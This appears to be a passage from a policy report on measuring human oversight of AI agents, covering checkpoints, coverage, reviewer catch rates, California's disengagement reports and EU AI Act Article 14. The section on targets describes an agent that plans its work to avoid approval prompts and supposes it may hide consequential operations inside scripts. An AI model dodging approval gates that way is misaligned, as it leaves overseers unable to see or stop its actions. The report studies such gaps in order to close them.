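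Naming a person as the approver doesn't reduce the harm either. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge", taking the blame for failures they couldn't realistically have prevented. The developer in B would be in that position if the company blamed them for the three operations inside the script.

An outside auditor can recalculate the gaps and call counts from the raw log. Coverage depends on the company's own list of consequential operations, so the auditor should ask when the company wrote the list and check a sample of untagged calls. The expected catches are the least reliable result because they rely on a catch rate taken from different people doing different work.

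Hsu and colleagues propose labels for such differences in evidence at financial firms. A claim about an agent is "asserted" if the firm has only compiled its own records, "validated" if the firm has tested the agent in its own environment, and "verified" if a qualified independent assessor has run the same tests.

### A minimum report

A reader can check a density figure only if the report includes the choices behind it. With these eight items, they can recalculate the main measures or see why that is impossible.

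| Item | What to state | Entry for Set-up B |
|---|---|---|
| System | Model, harness version, permission settings, connected tools and dates | The version and settings in force during the run |
| Definition of a checkpoint | Which events count, and whether an approval counts as an intervention | A person's answer to a plan, gate or diff; approvals are not interventions |
| Counts by type | Each kind of checkpoint, and how many changed the agent's course | 1 plan approval, 8 gates, 1 diff review |
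| Unit of action | What counts as one action, and whether subagents are included | 400 tool calls, subagents included; a script counts as one |
| Gaps | Median, time-weighted and longest, plus any sessions without a checkpoint | All gaps 22.2 minutes; no such sessions |
| Coverage | Both numbers in the fraction, and who tagged the operations, when and how | 9 of 12, from a list written before the run |
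| Catch rate | The rate, the false-alarm rate and the type of planted error, or "not measured" | Not measured |
| Task mix | Kinds of work, their length and their share of all calls | One billing migration |

A company that hasn't tested its reviewers should write "not measured" instead of borrowing the 13.6%. Readers can then try several catch rates themselves.

The system entry matters because the other results can change when the system does. Hsu and colleagues tie each profile to one deployment, including the agent's credentials and a named accountable owner. A new model, a new tool or a weaker control can narrow or void the profile. By the same logic, a company whose harness switches to automatic approval after an update should start a new report.

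Existing templates collect less information. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, includes a template in which organisations specify their types of intervention and whether these are real-time, scheduled or conditional. The prompts in A and the gates in B would both be "conditional", since they appear when the agent attempts certain actions. An inspector reading the two forms could miss the difference between 25% and 75% coverage.

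### When two published figures can be compared

Two figures are comparable if they count the same events, divide by the same unit and describe similar work. They should also come from the same kind of sample, whether of sessions or single tool calls.

Anthropic's 3.3 interventions per session cannot be compared with OpenAI's finding of interventions in over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, because the first is a count per session and the second is a share of tasks. The populations also differ. OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who manage projects, and its chart leaves out data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI hopes its disclosures will help the field move towards shared standards of measurement, but it would first have to define an intervention.

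Reporting checkpoint counts by type can let readers compare two companies that define a checkpoint differently. If only one includes diff reviews, a reader can subtract them from its total, which isn't possible when the company publishes only the total.

Differences in task mix are harder to see. Suppose two companies each log 10,000 tool calls and split them into short and long jobs.

| | Company X | Company Y |
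|---|---|---|
| Short jobs | 1,000 calls, 5 per checkpoint | 9,000 calls, 6 per checkpoint |
| Long jobs | 9,000 calls, 40 per checkpoint | 1,000 calls, 50 per checkpoint |
| All jobs together | 23.5 calls per checkpoint | 6.6 calls per checkpoint |

Y has fewer checkpoints per action on both kinds of job, but because most of its work is short, its overall figure makes it look more than three times as closely supervised. The fair comparison is within each kind of job. Hsu and colleagues go further and allow comparisons between institutions only in a separate "benchmarked" profile, which reports results under the same reference conditions.

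### When a measure becomes a target

A company under pressure to meet a target can often do so without supervising its agents any better. All the changes in this table would improve a reported figure for one of the two set-ups.

| Target | Change | Reported result | Effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 20 actions per checkpoint, B | The agent writes scripts that each replace two calls | 200 ÷ 10 = 20 | More operations may disappear inside scripts |
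| At most 20 actions per checkpoint, B | The harness adds ten prompts for file reads | 400 ÷ 20 = 20 | The same operations go unseen, and reviewers may tire |
| At least 90% coverage, B | The company relabels 18 harmless edits in the final diff as consequential | 27 ÷ 30 = 90% | None |
| At least 90% coverage, B | The company drops the three script operations from its list | 9 ÷ 9 = 100% | None |
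| No gap over 30 minutes, A | The harness asks "Continue?" three times after minute 110 | Longest gap 22.5 minutes | The person clicks without seeing any work |

Some of this could happen without anyone intending to cheat. The Prudentia agent described earlier has information about which calls need approval and plans its work to avoid them. This is useful if the policy covers every action that matters, but if the list is incomplete, an agent built to minimise approvals may use a script to do the job with fewer interruptions.

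An auditor can detect most of these changes from the minimum report. A "Continue?" click doesn't count as a checkpoint because it fails the information test, and the counts by type would show ten new prompts for file reads. Reclassification is harder to detect, so the company should keep dated versions of its list and let the auditor compare them. To check operations inside scripts, the auditor needs records from the database or mail server as well as the agent's log.

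A company could meet a target for catch rates by planting only obvious errors, so someone other than the team being tested should choose which errors to plant.

### California's disengagement reports

California has already tried counting human takeovers of an autonomous system. From 2014, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report each year how often a car "disengaged". The California Code of Regulations section *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined this as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when the technology failed or when safety required the test driver to take immediate control or, for driverless cars, required the deactivation. Companies also had to report their mileage and the cause of each disengagement.

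The definition left each company to judge which takeovers were necessary for safety. In its report for 2016, Waymo, Google's former self-driving car project, explained that its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year and that it considered the vast majority of these events routine. This was a defensible reading of the rule, since the DMV had said it didn't want manufacturers to report every "common or routine disengagement". But it meant that the published number covered only a small fraction of all disengagements.

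That choice strongly affected the results. For 2017, Waymo reported 63 disengagements, or one per 5,596 miles, according to Automotive Testing Technology International. If Waymo also had 10,000 routine disengagements that year and had classed 1% of them as safety-related, it would have reported about one per 2,200 miles.

Of the 20 companies that had to file disengagement reports for 2017, only nine gave specific data on why their technology had failed. Consumer Watchdog's *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* counted 2,304 disengagements in 507,126 miles across the dozen companies that drove, an average of one per 220 miles. Waymo drove about 70% of those miles, and the others disengaged about once per 69 miles. Waymo's lower rate could be due to better technology, easier roads or a narrower definition of disengagement, and the totals can't separate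 these explanations.

Developers had criticised the requirement for years. FenderBender's *Self-Driving Car Startups Question Data Mandate* (2020), relaying a Reuters report, describes their complaint that disengagements were not a relevant or accurate measure of technical progress. Developers had an interest in disclosing less, but the requirement did create a bad incentive, because a company whose drivers took over at the first sign of trouble would report worse numbers than one whose drivers waited. Consumer Watchdog's John Simpson defended the rules as the only way for the public to learn what companies were doing on its roads.

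The reports revealed failures that companies might otherwise have kept to themselves, but the figures were a poor basis for ranking companies. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), which announced the last annual figures before the rules changed, warns that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

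The reports also left out much of the driving. They excluded simulations, private roads and testing in other states, so a company could do its hardest tests elsewhere. More importantly, a company no longer had to report disengagements once it moved from a testing permit to a deployment permit. Waymo, which had a deployment permit, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025 and did not have to report disengagements for the miles it drove under that permit. A 2024 bill in the California Legislature, *CA AB3061*, would have extended reporting to deployed vehicles.

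The DMV instead abolished disengagement reports in regulations it adopted on 28 April 2026. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) sets out what replaced them:

- System failures: each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably.
- Immobilisations: each time a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and a person has to retrieve or drive it.
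- Hard braking during testing: a loss of at least 3 metres per second, at more than 5 metres per second squared for half a second or longer, on roads with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more.
- Miles travelled and crashes, in both testing and deployment.

Some of the new provisions take effect later than others, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

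Takeovers therefore still count, but only when they follow a malfunction. A car's sensors can show whether it braked hard enough to report, without anyone judging what safety required. For software agents, the closest equivalents to hard braking are writes to a live database, outgoing emails and changes to access rights, which other systems record even if the agent's log omits them. Regulators could define consequential operations as events like these, which would leave companies less room to reclassify them.

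The comparison is limited because disengagements measured how often a person had to take over from the technology, while checkpoint density measures how often a person had the chance to intervene. A low number could therefore be a good sign for disengagements but a bad sign for checkpoint density.

### Whether to require particular checkpoints

Anthropic argues that it is too early for governments to mandate specific ways for people and agents to interact. In its view, requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would rather have regulators ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. The company bases this on its finding that experienced Claude Code users approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more often.

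The measures support the objection to approving everything. The developer in the billing example would answer 400 prompts, which at 30 seconds each would take 200 minutes, as long as the agent's work. Coverage would be 100%. But if so many prompts lowered the catch rate from 17% to 5%, the early and late rates in Anthropic's test, the developer would stop an average of 0.6 bad operations, compared with 1.53 in Set-up B at the early rate.

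Anthropic's alternative is harder to test. The developer in Set-up A could have pressed escape at any moment in the last 90 minutes, and so was arguably in a position to intervene, yet nine of the 12 consequential operations ran without anyone seeing them in time. An inspector would need a longest gap, a coverage figure or a catch rate to distinguish that situation from effective monitoring. Anthropic's interruption rates aren't enough, because they don't show how many harmful actions users missed while monitoring.

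Anthropic also sells the agents that such a mandate would slow down, and its evidence comes mostly from programming. It acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare the results before release. In fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, it expects the shift towards monitoring to be slower or to take a different form.

The argument for fixed approval points is that a regulator can enforce them. An auditor can attempt a wire transfer and check whether the harness stops before making it. The T2 tier that Hsu and colleagues propose is stricter, because an agent loses that tier if people approve requests by reflex.

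Set-up B's eight gates give it three times the coverage of set-up A with fewer interruptions, but the migration script matches nothing on the list. A list written into law would have the same gaps unless it defined operations by their effects, such as "deletes customer records", and applied to scripts as well as single commands. Even then, the person at a working gate can approve everything.

Gates also take time, which gives companies a reason to shorten the list. *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes that an agent waiting for approval should pause only the steps that depend on the held action and continue with the rest. Once the person answers, the system would check the paused steps against current conditions before running them. The agent in B could keep writing documentation while the developer considers the email to customers. An analyst would then have to count the wait as working time,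 because the agent is no longer idle.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic's objection applies most strongly to requiring approval for every action, and much less to requiring it for a short list of irreversible ones, which the company itself advises users to review in person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes a similar middle course, placing human decisions at defined points according to risk and reversibility. On the evidence so far, a sensible rule would require approval for a few operations defined by their effects, publication of the minimum report, and periodic tests with planted errors. A required number of checkpoints per action or per hour would be much easier to satisfy with useless prompts.

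### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, including amendments up to 27 July 2026, requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, but sets no frequency for human checkpoints. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Providers must enable the people overseeing the system to understand and monitor it, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

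The article sets a number only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. In the terms used here, this is a blocking checkpoint with 100% coverage and two reviewers. If each reviewer caught 60% of false matches and their errors were independent, together they would catch 84%. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

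These duties don't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products under Annex I apply from 2 August 2028. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* from the Future of Privacy Forum gives 2 August 2026 as the original date for the Annex III rules.

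An agent that sifts job applications would fall within the high-risk categories, but one that replaces a shop's billing system probably would not. Adding checkpoints doesn't change either classification, because under the Commission's draft guidelines, quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system is high-risk. Splitting the work among several agents may not change the classification either, because the Commission may assess components that work together as one system, as Hogan Lovells notes.

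Article 14 has no metric, but the measures could provide evidence for some of its duties. A company could use its gaps to show that someone monitors the system, its coverage to show that a person can override an output in time, and its catch rate to show how much reviewers over-rely on the agent. A company using set-up A would have difficulty showing the first two, even with 26 checkpoints.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) supports reading the article this way. It contrasts Article 14 with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" and so seems to call for a person to take part in each decision. Article 14 instead calls for an overseer who can monitor the system and intervene without taking part in every decision. On this view, someone who approves everything without judgment is not providing oversight,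 and a prepared supervisor who intervenes only when necessary may provide better protection.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) doubts that such supervision is feasible. It criticises Article 14 for assuming that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions. The migration script in Set-up B supports this criticism, since a stop button is little use once the script's three operations have run. The objection is weaker for actions that a gate can hold before they run, because the reviewer doesn't have to keep up with the agent.

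More detailed guidance may come from technical standards. The Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a standard on human oversight, according to its *General FAQ*. The Serbian standards institute's record, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3* (2026), listed a draft on transparency and human oversight, EN 18229-3, as still at the project stage in March 2026. The draft covers AI systems in every sector, so it is more likely to specify what companies should document than how many checkpoints an agent needs.
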